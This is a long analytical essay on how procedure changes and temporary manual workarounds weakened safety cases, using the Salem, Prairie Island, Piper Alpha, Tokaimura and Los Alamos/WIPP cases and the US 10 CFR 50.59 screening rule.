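On 16 March 1996 the owner revised both the emergency procedure and the safety analysis report, the plant's official description of its design and accident analysis, to reflect the new tank and operator times. A reviewer comparing the two documents would have found that these times matched. The owner also screened the change and wrongly decided that it could go ahead without NRC approval.

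Both had departed from the design approved in 1989, in which flow was uninterrupted. The safety analysis report may have been a poor place to look for that design. According to the NRC's enforcement letter to the owner, *EA-97-182 & 97-257* (1997), the company had failed to update the report after the approval to describe the semi-automatic changeover. Its staff found the omission later, during a project to check the report.

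The NRC's approval contained errors too. Inspectors told the owner in 1997 that it was not meeting the 18 minutes in the 1989 evaluation. The owner searched the correspondence and found only two letters that discussed the time available. One gave 8.5 minutes for a reactor at or near operating temperature, and the other gave 18.5 minutes for one that had already cooled down. In July 1998 the NRC agreed to replace the 18 minutes with 8.5 and to correct the description of when crews armed the valves. The 18 minutes may have come from the letter about the cooled-down reactor, although halving the outflow gives a similar number.

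This correction makes the owner's conduct look somewhat better, since the owner had not used up a real 18-minute margin. It does not excuse the March 1996 change, because the requirement for uninterrupted flow did not depend on that figure.

### Enforcement and repair

The NRC discovered the change during a special inspection in March and April 1997, about a year after the owner made it. On 8 October it cited the owner for two violations connected with the changeover. First, the owner had changed the procedure and the safety analysis report without the approval it needed. Second, it had failed to report that the plant was outside its design basis. The rules required the owner to notify the agency within an hour and send a written report within 30 days. It had done neither by 17 April 1997, though it had identified the problem on 1 November 1995.

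The NRC classed the two violations together as a Severity Level III problem, a level at which it considers a fine, but it did not impose one. The owner had already received a $600,000 penalty in October 1995 for similar weaknesses in its engineering programmes, and the NRC judged the owner's corrective actions prompt and effective.

The inspectors found another unapproved change in the same cooling system. The owner had revised the procedures and the safety analysis report for higher flow through the low-pressure pumps. Its calculations relied on pressure inside the containment building to keep water flowing into the pumps, but in 1989 the NRC had accepted the pumps' water supply based on calculations that did not rely on that pressure. The NRC did not cite this violation, which stemmed from work before a long shutdown and which the owner had since addressed.

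The owner rewrote the emergency procedure so that crews could finish the changeover without interrupting the flow. Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, recalculated the tank's drain time and in May 1997 arrived at 9.5 minutes for a large break. It identified the accumulator line break as the most limiting accident for the changeover. In that accident the crew had 11.2 minutes, compared with 7.9 in the earlier evaluation.

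The owner then had every operating crew perform the revised procedure on the simulator. According to the NRC, all the crews finished well within the time needed to keep the water flowing. The agency's inspectors reviewed the new calculation and the measured crew times in June and accepted both. In its accounts of these trials, the NRC does not say whether the simulator could reproduce the stuck valve by then.

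Both Salem reactors had been shut down since mid-1995 because of wider performance problems. NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1997) records that Unit 2 returned to commercial operation on 30 August 1997, after the owner had corrected the procedure. Unit 2 therefore never ran at power under the March 1996 version of the procedure.

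## Temporary workarounds and the backup equipment an analysis relies on

The crew at Salem risked running out of time for its manual steps. Even a step that the crew completes correctly and in time can weaken a safety case if it takes away backup equipment that the analysis relies on for a different failure. Temporary workarounds are especially prone to this. When engineers find that a system falls short of its design, they look for something operators can do until it is repaired. They tend to judge that step by how well it makes up for the shortfall, and may overlook its effect on other equipment.

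### The emergency intake at Prairie Island

In June 1995 the owner of the Prairie Island plant questioned whether the emergency intake, a water line built to survive an earthquake, could supply the plant's cooling water pumps. The test done before the plant opened had not confirmed the flow at the lowest river level in the design, and nobody had used the result to calculate the flow at that level. When the owner tested the line in November, it fell short of its design flow even with the river at its normal height, and engineers concluded that it could not reach that flow when the river was low.

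The owner first entered a limiting condition for operation, a licence rule that typically gives a plant a fixed time to restore equipment or shut down. To get out of that condition, it wrote the safety analysis that relied on operators to shut off nonessential users by hand. The owner assumed that, during the hour operators might need, the ordinary intake canal would last and the river would not fall to its low level.

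The workaround therefore depended on an unprotected canal during an earthquake, the event for which the plant had a separate, earthquake-resistant line. If the canal had collapsed in the first few minutes, every user would have drawn on the undersized line while operators were still closing valves.

The NRC reviewed the analysis in December 1995 and objected to both parts of it. The plant's safety analysis report had never evaluated the canal as a source of water after an earthquake. The agency described possible mistakes in closing the valves only as errors of omission and commission. An operator could leave essential equipment short of water by forgetting a valve, or cut off equipment the earthquake hadn't damaged by closing the wrong one. The NRC concluded that such errors could cause an accident or malfunction that the report did not cover, or make a malfunction of safety equipment more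 likely.

This did not prove that the plan would have failed. A change of this kind might still be acceptable under the NRC's rules, but the owner needed approval before relying on it.

### Stopping a redundant pump to protect the sump

Eight years later the NRC itself suggested a workaround that affected backup equipment. It concerned the sump that supplies the emergency pumps during recirculation. The jet from a broken pipe can strip insulation, paint and concrete from its surroundings, and water washes some of this debris down to the sump. The debris forms a mat on the sump screen, which can hold back so much water that the pumps lose suction.

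Designers had typically assumed that half of the screen would stay clear. By 1985 the NRC knew that this assumption was not always cautious, but it did not require existing plants to replace it. In the 1990s, debris clogged strainers at several boiling-water reactors. At Barsebäck in Sweden, for example, a relief valve opened by mistake in 1992, and mineral wool plugged two strainers.

In Bulletin 2003-01, the NRC (2003) gave owners of pressurised-water reactors 60 days to confirm that their sumps met the rules with debris taken into account, or to describe interim measures. It suggested cleaning the containment building more thoroughly, training operators to recognise a clogged sump and arranging extra water to refill the tank. It also suggested delaying the switch to the sump, for instance by shutting down redundant pumps not needed for cooling.

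Stopping a pump makes the tank empty more slowly, so the pumps switch to the sump later, when the fuel gives off less heat. Less water then flows through the screen, so it carries less debris and loses less pressure. The idle pump also avoids debris that would damage it if it were running.

The second pump is redundant only while the first one works. The usual analysis, in which one diesel generator fails at the start, shows that one set of pumps is enough if it runs throughout. But stopping a pump on purpose does not count as the single failure, so this analysis does not show that the crew can do without the other set. The analysts still have to assume that the running pump fails, which leaves no pump running until the crew restarts the idle one.

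To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose two running pumps each fail independently with probability 0.01. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the crew has stopped one pump and it fails to restart with probability 0.1, the chance of losing the flow for good is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times as high. The chance of at least a temporary interruption is 0.01, a hundred times as high as with both running.

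If r is the probability that a running pump fails and s the probability that a stopped pump fails to restart, stopping one pump multiplies the chance of a lasting loss by s/r. Better pumps lower both probabilities, but the factor stays the same if both fall by the same proportion. Westinghouse's *Evaluation of Potential ERG and EPG Changes to Address NRC Bulletin 2003-01* (2004), prepared for a group of plant owners, puts the probability of failure to start at roughly ten times that of failure to run over a given period, which matches the ratio in the illustration. But Westinghouse also considers a restart very likely because the pump was running shortly before, which would make the factor smaller.

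The benefit of stopping one pump depends on how much it reduces the risk of clogging, which affects both pumps at once and so makes their failures less independent than the illustration assumes. The bulletin cites a February 2003 study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which found that operator measures could cut the added risk from clogging about tenfold. Let q be the probability that debris blocks the sump when both pumps run. If stopping one pump reduced q by a factor of ten, it would lower the risk from clogging by 0.9q and raise the risk from pump failures by 0.0009, so the total risk would fall only if q were above 0.001. If stopping the pump removed a quarter of the clogging risk instead, q would have to exceed 0.0036.

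The tenfold figure probably overstates the benefit of stopping a pump before the sump clogs, which the study did not measure. According to the NRC, the study used a generic model to analyse actions to recover from a clogged sump. Its result supports preparing crews for clogging. In the 2003 slides *NRC Generic Communications on GSI-191*, Lehning told owners that interim measures should not increase risk or violate regulatory requirements. To meet the first condition, an owner needed some estimate of how much risk a measure would remove and how much it would add.

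### How the owners evaluated the trade

The owners' group advised plants not to add pump-stopping steps until it had finished a common evaluation, due by the end of March 2004. In that evaluation, Westinghouse examined eleven possible operator actions, including several that stopped a pump. It judged these mainly by what would happen if the crew stopped one pump and the other then failed.

| Pump to stop | When | If the remaining pump fails | Westinghouse's view |
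|---|---|---|---|
| Containment spray | Before the switch to the sump | Fan coolers may control the pressure until a restart | Acceptable at most plants |
| High-pressure injection | Before the switch | In a small break, reactor pressure may be too high for the low-pressure pumps to help | Not recommended |
| Low-pressure injection | Before the switch | In a large break, the core starts to heat up after about 10 minutes | Not recommended |
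| High-pressure injection | After the switch | The fuel gives off little enough heat to allow a restart | Acceptable under set conditions |

The low-pressure case shows that the worst case in the original analysis may not cover the one created by a manual step. In the simulation, all the pumps started as designed after a large break. The crew stopped one of the two low-pressure pumps at 10 minutes, and one second later a failure disabled the other, along with one of the two high-pressure pumps. The core temperature began to rise at 20 minutes. Elsewhere in the evaluation, Westinghouse assumed that operators would take 10 minutes to notice a loss of injection and restore it, which would have left them no margin. This sequence starts with twice as much working equipment as the usual analysis assumes, but in the usual analysis at least one low-pressure pump is always running at this stage.

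Losing the pump becomes less dangerous as the fuel cools. If the only running high-pressure pump failed 40 minutes after the reactor shut down, the crew would have about 15 minutes before the core temperature rose. Both results came from best-estimate calculations, which leave out the deliberately pessimistic assumptions of licensing analysis. Westinghouse advised each plant to repeat the 40-minute calculation for itself.

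The effect of stopping the spray pumps depended on the fan coolers, which also remove heat from the containment building. At the Combustion Engineering plant that Westinghouse used as a reference, two of the four coolers could control the pressure even if all spray stopped 10 minutes into the accident. A plant with weaker coolers might not have that protection. Westinghouse noted that nobody had analysed a total interruption of spray, and advised owners to reject the step if their own analysis showed too little time for a restart.

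The benefits also varied. Stopping a spray pump delayed the switch to the sump by about 40 minutes in two small breaks that the company modelled, but hardly at all in a large one. Its main benefit was to cut the flow through the screen by 15 to 35 per cent, depending on the plant. A high-pressure injection pump delivers less than a tenth as much water as a spray pump, so stopping one did much less for the screen. The two early injection steps that Westinghouse rejected would have put core cooling at risk, and the high-pressure one would have brought very little relief.

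The new steps would also take time. Westinghouse allowed about two minutes for stopping a spray pump, three for a set of injection pumps and five for both. It recommended that crews first complete any actions with tight time limits, such as stopping the reactor coolant pumps. Otherwise, a step meant to protect the sump could have led crews to stop the coolant pumps dangerously late, delaying an action credited in the safety analysis.

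In its evaluation, Westinghouse used arrows to rate combinations of actions on three measures: preventing a sump blockage, diagnosing one, and injecting water after one. The combination with the best ratings included stopping a low-pressure pump early, which the same evaluation advised against. None of the measures covered losing the remaining pump while the sump was still clear, so an action could score well even if it made that loss more dangerous.

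The company also drafted wording for owners to add to their safety analysis reports. According to the draft, the single failure after one pump is deliberately stopped is the loss of the running pump, which stops injection until the crew restarts the idle one. The draft describes this sequence as less severe than the old case with one set of equipment. It leaves the number of minutes blank, and each plant needed its own analysis to justify the claim.

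This would have made the report and the procedure agree again, but the wording assumes that the idle pump restarts. The single-failure criterion allows that assumption, because a failed restart would be a second failure. An owner could therefore meet the criterion while accepting the tenfold increase in the illustration.

The NRC reported that all owners of pressurised-water reactors answered the bulletin with interim measures and candidate operator actions. NRC (2005) instructed its inspectors to confirm that each plant had carried out or scheduled the measures it had promised, and to review the owner's safety evaluation if the owner had modified the plant. The NRC did not ask them to do this review where an owner had changed only its procedures, although stopping a pump is a procedural change.

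### The fire pumps on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. UK platforms did not yet need safety cases, so the comparison here is with the platform's design. The fire pumps were designed to start automatically, but they were in manual mode that night.

Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that the crew switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea. The pumps drew in seawater through pipes under the platform, and a few years earlier one had sucked in a diver, who survived. Grilles covered the pipes, but a pump that started without warning could still pull in and seriously injure anyone within about five metres. Diving was so regular that the pumps were on manual most of the time.

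The pumps were a real danger to divers, but other platforms managed it by keeping in close contact with their divers and overriding the pumps only while somebody was working near the inlets, which was fairly rare. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, wrote that Piper Alpha was the only platform to keep its pumps on manual throughout diving operations. Its operator, Occidental, had continued the practice despite a recommendation to change it.

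According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the fire pumps in manual mode had to be started from a switch beside each pump, so smoke that kept people away from the switches would disable all of them. After the first explosion, at about 22:00, men tried to reach the pumps, but smoke and fire stopped them. The platform's own system put no water on the fires.

It is uncertain how much difference automatic pumps would have made. Water could not have put out the burning oil, but it might have cooled the steel and pipes enough to prevent or delay the rupture of the first gas line about 20 minutes later. Macleod and Richardson consider the platform doomed after that rupture. They note that the first explosion may have broken the water main or damaged the pump controls. Cullen found that scale would have blocked many of the spray heads, a long-standing problem that Occidental had not finished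 fixing. Setting the pumps to manual therefore removed a chance, perhaps a small one, of slowing the fire.

### When a temporary measure has no expiry date

The fire pumps on Piper Alpha were supposed to return to automatic each time the divers left the water. Because divers were in the water so often, the pumps were normally on manual. Other platforms protected their divers with a narrower rule, under which the pumps were on manual only while divers were working near the inlets.

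At Prairie Island, the owner's safety analysis would have taken the plant out of a licence condition and replaced that condition with a manual step that had no stated end. Under NRC guidance at the time, a manual substitute for an automatic action was supposed to be temporary, and the plant was expected to correct the automatic action "promptly", a term more open to dispute than a date.

The interim sump measures were to apply until each owner had finished evaluating its plant, but Westinghouse already expected some of them to become permanent changes to the emergency guidelines. The inspection instruction was set to expire on 31 December 2005, and the NRC closed out the responses to its bulletin that month. A later NRC schedule, which lists work completed in June 2008, still shows the sump problem as unresolved. The special inspections therefore ended at least two and a half years before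 the NRC resolved it.

A workaround can also outlast its benefit. In the illustration, if the owner installs a larger screen and the chance of clogging falls below 0.001, stopping a pump adds more risk than it removes, even under the generous tenfold assumption. Operators would see no sign of this in the control room, because the step would still work as written. To prevent this, the owner can state in the procedure which event ends the step, such as the installation of the new screen, and set a date by which somebody must either justify keeping the step or delete it.

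## Work instructions that replace the process the analysis approved

At Prairie Island the owner added a manual step to a system that otherwise stayed as designed. In routine production work, people may rewrite the instructions several times, until the process is no longer the one the regulator approved. This happened in the 1990s at JCO's small uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan. On 30 September 1999, workers there poured too much uranium into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a single revised instruction led workers to pack nuclear waste with a material that could burn.

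### How shape and mass prevent a chain reaction

When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1, a state called criticality.

Uranium-235 makes up 0.72 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. JCO mostly handled uranium for power stations, enriched to 5 per cent or less. In September 1999 it was preparing uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent for Joyo, an experimental reactor.

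A neutron that escapes the vessel cannot split atoms inside it. Neutrons appear throughout the liquid but leave only through its surface, so k stays lower in a vessel with a lot of surface for its volume, such as a tall, narrow column. If the column is narrow enough, k stays below 1 no matter how much uranium it holds. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in Clefs CEA, the magazine of the French atomic energy commission, calls this "safe geometry".

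JCO's licence limited uranium enriched to between 16 and 20 per cent to 2.4 kg, according to *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), by a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The licence also restricted the shape of the buffer column, a narrow vessel in the middle of the process. The precipitation tank at the end was wider, at 45 cm across and 61 cm high, so its safety depended entirely on people keeping to the mass limit.

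Forty litres of solution would stand about 25 cm deep in that tank. In a column 15 cm across, a width chosen for illustration, it would stand about 2.3 metres tall and have roughly 60 per cent more surface area.

Water around a vessel raises k because it reflects some escaping neutrons back. The precipitation tank had a jacket of cooling water to remove heat from the chemical reaction that normally took place there. According to Clefs CEA, the amount of uranium in the tank on the day of the accident would not have become critical without that water.

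### An approved process that was awkward to use

JCO was filling an order for uranium dissolved in nitric acid. Under the approved procedure, workers dissolved uranium powder in a dissolution tank and moved the solution to a buffer column, where nitrogen bubbles mixed it. The column also controlled how much solution went on to the precipitation tank.

The product had to be uniform across each lot, which was about 40 litres and contained 14.5 kg of uranium, six times the batch limit. The workers therefore had to dissolve at least six batches separately and then even out the differences between them. At first they did this by cross-blending, or combining portions of different batches.

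The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the official Japanese inquiry, judges this way of dissolving and mixing a production lot inappropriate. It recommends assessing in advance a process's ease of use as well as its safety. NRC (2000), a US regulatory staff review of the accident, instead considered the original instructions adequate for safe operation. Both judgements can be right, because a procedure may be safe when followed but tedious enough that people look for a shortcut.

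The safety analysis already had a gap before the work instructions replaced the approved process. The licensing reviewers had focused on equipment design, and the documents they worked from did not adequately describe how workers would redissolve the purified powder. The reviewers concluded that there was "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures. The NRC staff objected that this conclusion relied heavily on people obeying limits. Because the reviewers had ruled out the accident, they did not require a criticality alarm.

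### The changes in order

Accounts date JCO's changes differently, mostly because workers changed their practice before the company changed its manual. The clearest sequence is in a diagram from the Nuclear Safety Commission's final report, which Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues redrew in *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*. It shows workers dissolving powder in steel buckets from around 1993 and mixing in the buffer column from 1995. The IAEA dates the written procedure that allowed buckets to November 1996. These dates fit the NRC's finding that practice had departed from the approved procedure several years before JCO wrote a second one.

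| Period | Where workers dissolved the powder | Where they evened out the batches | Approved by the regulator | In the company's manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original practice | Dissolution tank | Cross-blending | Yes | Yes |
| From about 1993 | Steel bucket | Cross-blending | No | Not at first |
| From 1995 | Steel bucket | Buffer column, several batches together | No | Apparently, from 1996 |
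| September 1999 | Steel bucket | Precipitation tank, seven batches together | No | No |

Clefs CEA gives a slightly different account of the early years, in which workers stored the solution in narrow columns from 1993. It also reports that the 1996 change extended the use of buckets from purified uranium to impure uranium.

The buckets probably added little danger of a chain reaction by themselves, because they held 10 litres, not much more than one batch. But once the solution was in an open bucket, workers could carry it past the buffer column and pour it into any vessel they could reach.

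Mixing in the column was a more serious change. Workers later said that as much as 16 kg of uranium had gone into it during the 1995 and 1996 production runs, nearly seven times the mass limit. The column's narrow shape kept k below 1, so nothing went wrong. The workers took this as evidence that 16 kg was a safe amount, although it was evidence only for a narrow vessel.

The accounts also disagree about who approved the manual. According to Clefs CEA, JCO's safety group had accepted the first two changes. The NRC found that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the second procedure without the safety management division. The NRC's version is more likely to be right, because the Nuclear Safety Commission criticises JCO for not requiring the approval of its safety management chief or its chief fuel technician.

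### The precipitation tank

In September 1999 the workers did not follow even the company's own manual. They dissolved each batch in a bucket, as the manual allowed, but then poured the solution through a funnel into the precipitation tank, which had a mechanical stirrer. They thereby replaced a vessel that was safe at any fill level with one that was safe only if they stopped after the first batch.

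The workers poured four batches, about 26 litres in total, into the tank on 29 September and continued the next morning. At around 10:35, as they added the seventh batch, the tank became critical. It held about 16.6 kg of uranium. One worker saw a blue flash, and radiation alarms sounded.

Six batches would have come to about 14.4 kg, six times the limit, without starting a sustained reaction. This generous margin also meant that the workers could exceed the limit five times without any sign of danger, and the seventh batch looked no different to them from the previous six.

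The enrichment also made the workers' experience misleading. For uranium enriched to 5 per cent, the mass limit was 16 kg, which contains 0.8 kg of uranium-235. The 16.6 kg in the tank contained about 3.1 kg of uranium-235, nearly four times as much. Clefs CEA suggests that the workers applied the limit they knew from the less enriched material.

The reaction lasted about 20 hours. Heat and radiation filled the solution with bubbles, which made it less dense and lowered k. When the bubbles cleared, the reaction started again, and the water jacket kept cooling the solution. Early on 1 October, teams of JCO employees stopped the reaction by draining the jacket, then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. One of the three workers died 12 weeks after the accident and another after seven months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. The third had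 been in charge of the work and was further from the tank.

### Who at JCO knew the reason

The workers said they used the tank because the buffer column was inconvenient, working conditions were bad, and they wanted to finish the dissolving early so they could train newcomers joining in October. None of these reasons suggests that they knew they were taking a serious risk. JCO had not trained them about criticality. It had also not displayed the mass limits for different enrichments, so workers could not have checked the limit at the tank.

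Tsuchiya and colleagues report that before starting, the workers asked an expert in the company's management whether they could safely mix the solution in the precipitation tank. The expert said yes, apparently thinking of low-enriched uranium. In Clefs CEA's account, the supervisor asked a production engineer, who could have consulted the safety managers but saw no need to. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. Either way, asking only about the tank was not enough, because the answer also depended on the uranium's enrichment and the number of batches.

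Some people at JCO understood that the rules forbade the new methods. Company spokesmen told reporters that JCO had not submitted its second procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it. But a manager can know that a method is forbidden without knowing why. A manager who thinks of a limit as paperwork may expect trouble with an inspector without realizing that exceeding the limit could cause an accident.

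Tsuchiya and colleagues report that JCO also cut its technical staff, the people most likely to know whether a plan was safe, from 34 to 20. The company's revenue fell by about 48 per cent between 1993 and 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*. The Nuclear Safety Commission found it hard to link cost-cutting directly to the accident, and instead blamed a decline in employees' ethical awareness. That explanation fits the managers who hid the manual better than the workers who asked whether their plan was safe.

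Outsiders had little chance to notice the change. According to the NRC, the Japanese regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. The IAEA records an inspection in March 1995, but it covered only a storage area. Workers rarely mixed lots for Joyo, and neither inspection would have shown how they did it. The September 1999 run was the first in about three years, and two of the three workers had never operated the process.

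The official account is incomplete. Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident* points out that most of the company and government documents that became available after the criminal trial were unpublished during the Nuclear Safety Commission's inquiry. These documents could change our understanding of who knew what, though several independent reports support the amount of uranium and the order of the main changes.

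### The absorbent at Los Alamos

The US Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from nuclear weapons production at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt bed more than 600 metres below the New Mexico desert. On the night of 14 February 2014, a drum from Los Alamos ruptured there and released radioactive material. Nobody was underground, but East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* reports that 21 workers tested positive for low-level exposure.

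The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Nitrates are oxidisers, meaning they supply oxygen to a fire, so they are hazardous if mixed with something that can act as fuel. Such waste may also contain liquid, which WIPP restricts, so packers have to add an absorbent.

Specialists who advised on difficult waste had recommended a mineral absorbent, either zeolite or a clay-type cat litter. A mineral soaks up liquid and dilutes the salts with material that cannot burn, but only the first purpose is obvious to a person packing a drum.

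In August 2012 Los Alamos revised its packing procedure to deal with these salts. The new instruction called for an organic absorbent, and the packers used a cat litter made from wheat. The litter soaked up liquid, but it also put fuel in with the oxidiser. A common explanation is that somebody misheard or miswrote "inorganic" as "organic". The instruction still required a minimum ratio of absorbent to waste, which makes sense when the absorbent is a mineral that dilutes the salts but is harmful when it is a fuel.

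The laboratory approved the revision and put it into use, although a chemist who knew the purpose of the absorbent could have caught the mistake by reading one line. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that the laboratory had changed the procedure contrary to the department's technical guidance. Its contractor had also failed to make sure that changes to waste treatment were properly documented, reviewed and approved, or that they met environmental requirements.

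Staff had another chance to catch the error during packing, when packers reported foaming and smoke from some of the waste. Supervisors told them to wait until it stopped. Without an explanation of what the absorbent was supposed to prevent, staff could mistake a visible chemical reaction for a nuisance.

Los Alamos packed the drum in December 2013, and WIPP placed it underground the following month. In 2015, the department's accident investigation board concluded that organic material and nitrate salts had reacted inside it. The reaction produced heat and gas until the drum gave way. The board could not attribute the reaction to the litter alone, because packers had also used an organic chemical to neutralise acidic liquid. The exact chemistry is therefore less certain, but both materials were fuels that the packers had added to an oxidiser.

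WIPP's own safety case depended on how other sites packed the drums they sent. The repository's rules excluded waste that could ignite or react, and its operators relied on those sites to comply. A change to a work instruction at Los Alamos therefore undermined an assumption in WIPP's safety case, and WIPP's staff, several hours' drive away, had no reason to read that instruction.

### Obeying the instruction and breaking it

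Stricter discipline might have prevented the accident at Tokaimura, where workers used the precipitation tank even though JCO's own unapproved manual did not permit it. It would not have kept wheat litter out of the drums at Los Alamos, because the packers were following their procedure when they added it.

A written reason could have helped in both places. A notice on the precipitation tank might have read: "One batch only, 2.4 kg at this enrichment. This tank is wide, and more uranium can start a chain reaction." The workers had already asked whether the tank was safe, which is some reason to think they would have followed the notice. At Los Alamos, the step could have called for a mineral absorbent "because anything that burns can react with the salts". If someone had then typed "organic", the instruction would have contradicted itself, and a reviewer who knew no chemistry could have noticed.

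In both cases, the safety knowledge existed outside the work instructions. At JCO, it was reflected in the licence conditions and the shape of the column, and staff who had left or whom nobody consulted may also have had it. At Los Alamos, the specialists had included it in their advice, but the instruction that reached the packers specified an absorbent that could burn, so it cannot have explained that the absorbent must not be combustible.

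Writing the reason for a step beside it would not have prevented every departure from the approved process. JCO's managers withheld a procedure that they expected the regulator to refuse, and an explanation does little to stop people who have decided to go ahead. Stopping them takes formal change review by somebody independent of production. Notes also go out of date, and whoever revises a step can delete the reason unless a written link ties the step to the safety claim it supports.

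At both sites, past success was poor evidence of safety. JCO's workers had mixed 16 kg in the column without harm because the column was narrow. They then poured six batches into the tank without harm because those batches had not yet used up the margin. Los Alamos packed hundreds of drums with organic litter, and nearly all of them stayed intact because they happened not to get hot enough. Someone who knew why the limit or the material mattered would have recognized these reasons.

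## Screening procedure changes against the safety analysis

JCO and Los Alamos both introduced new work instructions without effectively reviewing how they would affect safety. Change screening is meant to force that review, but the result depends heavily on the screener's judgement. Salem's owner screened its March 1996 procedure but wrongly concluded that it needed no approval.

### The US rule as a sequence of questions

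US reactor owners screen changes under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule that dates from 1962. It lets them change a plant without the NRC's approval if the change does not alter the basis on which the agency licensed the plant.

The process starts with a proposed change to the plant or its procedures, or with a test that the safety analysis report does not describe. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, a procedure is covered if it contains information described in the report, including assumed operator actions and response times. An owner who cuts the time allowed for a credited action from eleven minutes to nine has therefore made a change, even if nobody has touched the equipment. The screener then works through these questions:

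1. Does another regulation set more specific criteria for this kind of change? If so, the owner follows that regulation instead.
2. Does the change require new technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits and required tests? If so, the owner must apply for a licence amendment.
3. Does it affect a design function, the way people perform or control that function, or the evaluation showing that it will work? If not, the owner can go ahead.
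4. Does it meet any of eight criteria for an unacceptable effect on the safety analysis? A single yes means that the owner needs a licence amendment before using the change.
5. If every answer is no, the owner can use the change. It must keep a written evaluation of the reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Nuclear engineers often use "screening" only for the question about design functions, and call the work on the eight criteria an "evaluation".

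If the screener answers yes, the change may still be safe, and the owner can apply for approval, redesign it or drop it. A wrong no is harder to detect than a wrong yes, because an unreviewed step goes into use and nobody may notice for years. A wrong yes loses the owner time and money, and the owner knows it.

### The old test and the eight criteria

Until 2001, owners had to decide whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". According to NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that replaced this test, a change needed approval if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety analysis report had evaluated. It also needed approval if it might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a margin of safety defined in the basis for the technical specifications.

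Read literally, the rule required approval even for a change that made a pump very slightly more likely to fail. The term also led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it, so the agency dropped it. NRC staff had already reported that they and the owners interpreted unclear parts of the rule differently (NRC, 1997).

The new version took effect in March 2001, after the NRC issued guidance on it. It splits up the old compound questions and allows increases that are no more than "minimal". The second column of the table applies the new criteria to Salem's March 1996 procedure, which the NRC judged only under the old test.

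| A change needs approval if it would | Salem's procedure |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | No. The changeover begins after the pipe has broken. |
| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | Yes. Crews had to stop pumps and restart them soon afterwards. |
| More than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident in the report | Possibly, if a late restart let the fuel overheat. |
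| More than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction in the report | Possibly, if the tank valve stuck and delayed the crew. |
| Create the possibility of a different type of accident | Probably not. It was still a loss-of-coolant accident. |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Probably. If the pumps did not restart, the core would lose injection. |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the cladding | Not by the owner's calculation, which kept the fuel under water. |
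| Depart from the method of evaluation described in the report | Unclear. It depends on how the owner calculated the interruption. |

Salem's owner would therefore have needed approval under either version, though on fewer grounds under the new one. The NRC staff's objections to stopping and restarting the pumps concerned the likelihood of a malfunction, which both versions cover. The owner's calculation that the fuel would stay under water did not address those objections because it covered only the consequences of an interruption.

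### Industry guidance on manual steps

The rule does not define "minimal". For a definition, owners generally use NEI 96-07, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a late draft of the revised version, traces NEI 96-07 to an earlier industry guideline, NSAC-125. The NRC endorsed the revision in November 2000 in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

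Under NEI 96-07, a procedure change needs the full evaluation if it adversely affects how people perform or control a design function. For example, if the safety analysis report describes eight basic steps for starting the reactor, dropping one requires the evaluation, but merging some on paper without changing what operators do does not. Edits to instructions for severe accidents outside the plant's design basis also do not need the evaluation if the report does not describe those instructions.

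During screening, replacing an automatic action with a manual one, or the reverse, always counts as adverse. A screener therefore can't dismiss the change early by arguing that operators are reliable, and has to evaluate it against all eight criteria.

The owner may still not need approval. The guideline accepts a new or modified operator action as no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction under four conditions:

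- The action and its time limit are in the plant's procedures and training.
- The owner has shown that the crew can finish in time under the expected workload and surroundings.
- The evaluation considers whether the crew could recover from credible errors, and how long that would take.
- The evaluation considers the effect on plant systems.

Salem's owner could not have met all four, because its simulator trials did not include the stuck tank valve and its analysis omitted credible operator errors.

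The old and new tests differ more for a milder change. Suppose Salem had only introduced three-point communication, and trials covering the stuck valve had shown crews finishing with a minute to spare even after a credible mistake. A strict reader of the old test could have objected that the seconds lost to communication might make failure more probable. Under the 1999 criteria and the guideline, the owner could probably have gone ahead.

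The guideline also counts an increase as more than minimal if a calculation shows that a component has become more than twice as likely to malfunction. Judging by Westinghouse's tenfold ratio between failures to start and failures to run, restarting a pump can easily exceed that threshold, although Westinghouse expected a recently stopped pump to start more reliably.

### Extra manual steps that needed no approval

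The NRC described a third change in its notice on Salem and Prairie Island, this one to a plant's post-accident sampling system. Staff use the system to draw samples, such as reactor water, and estimate how badly an accident has damaged the fuel. After the owner modified it, putting it into service required more manual steps. The system no longer matched its description in the safety analysis report, but the NRC concluded that the change was not an unreviewed safety question.

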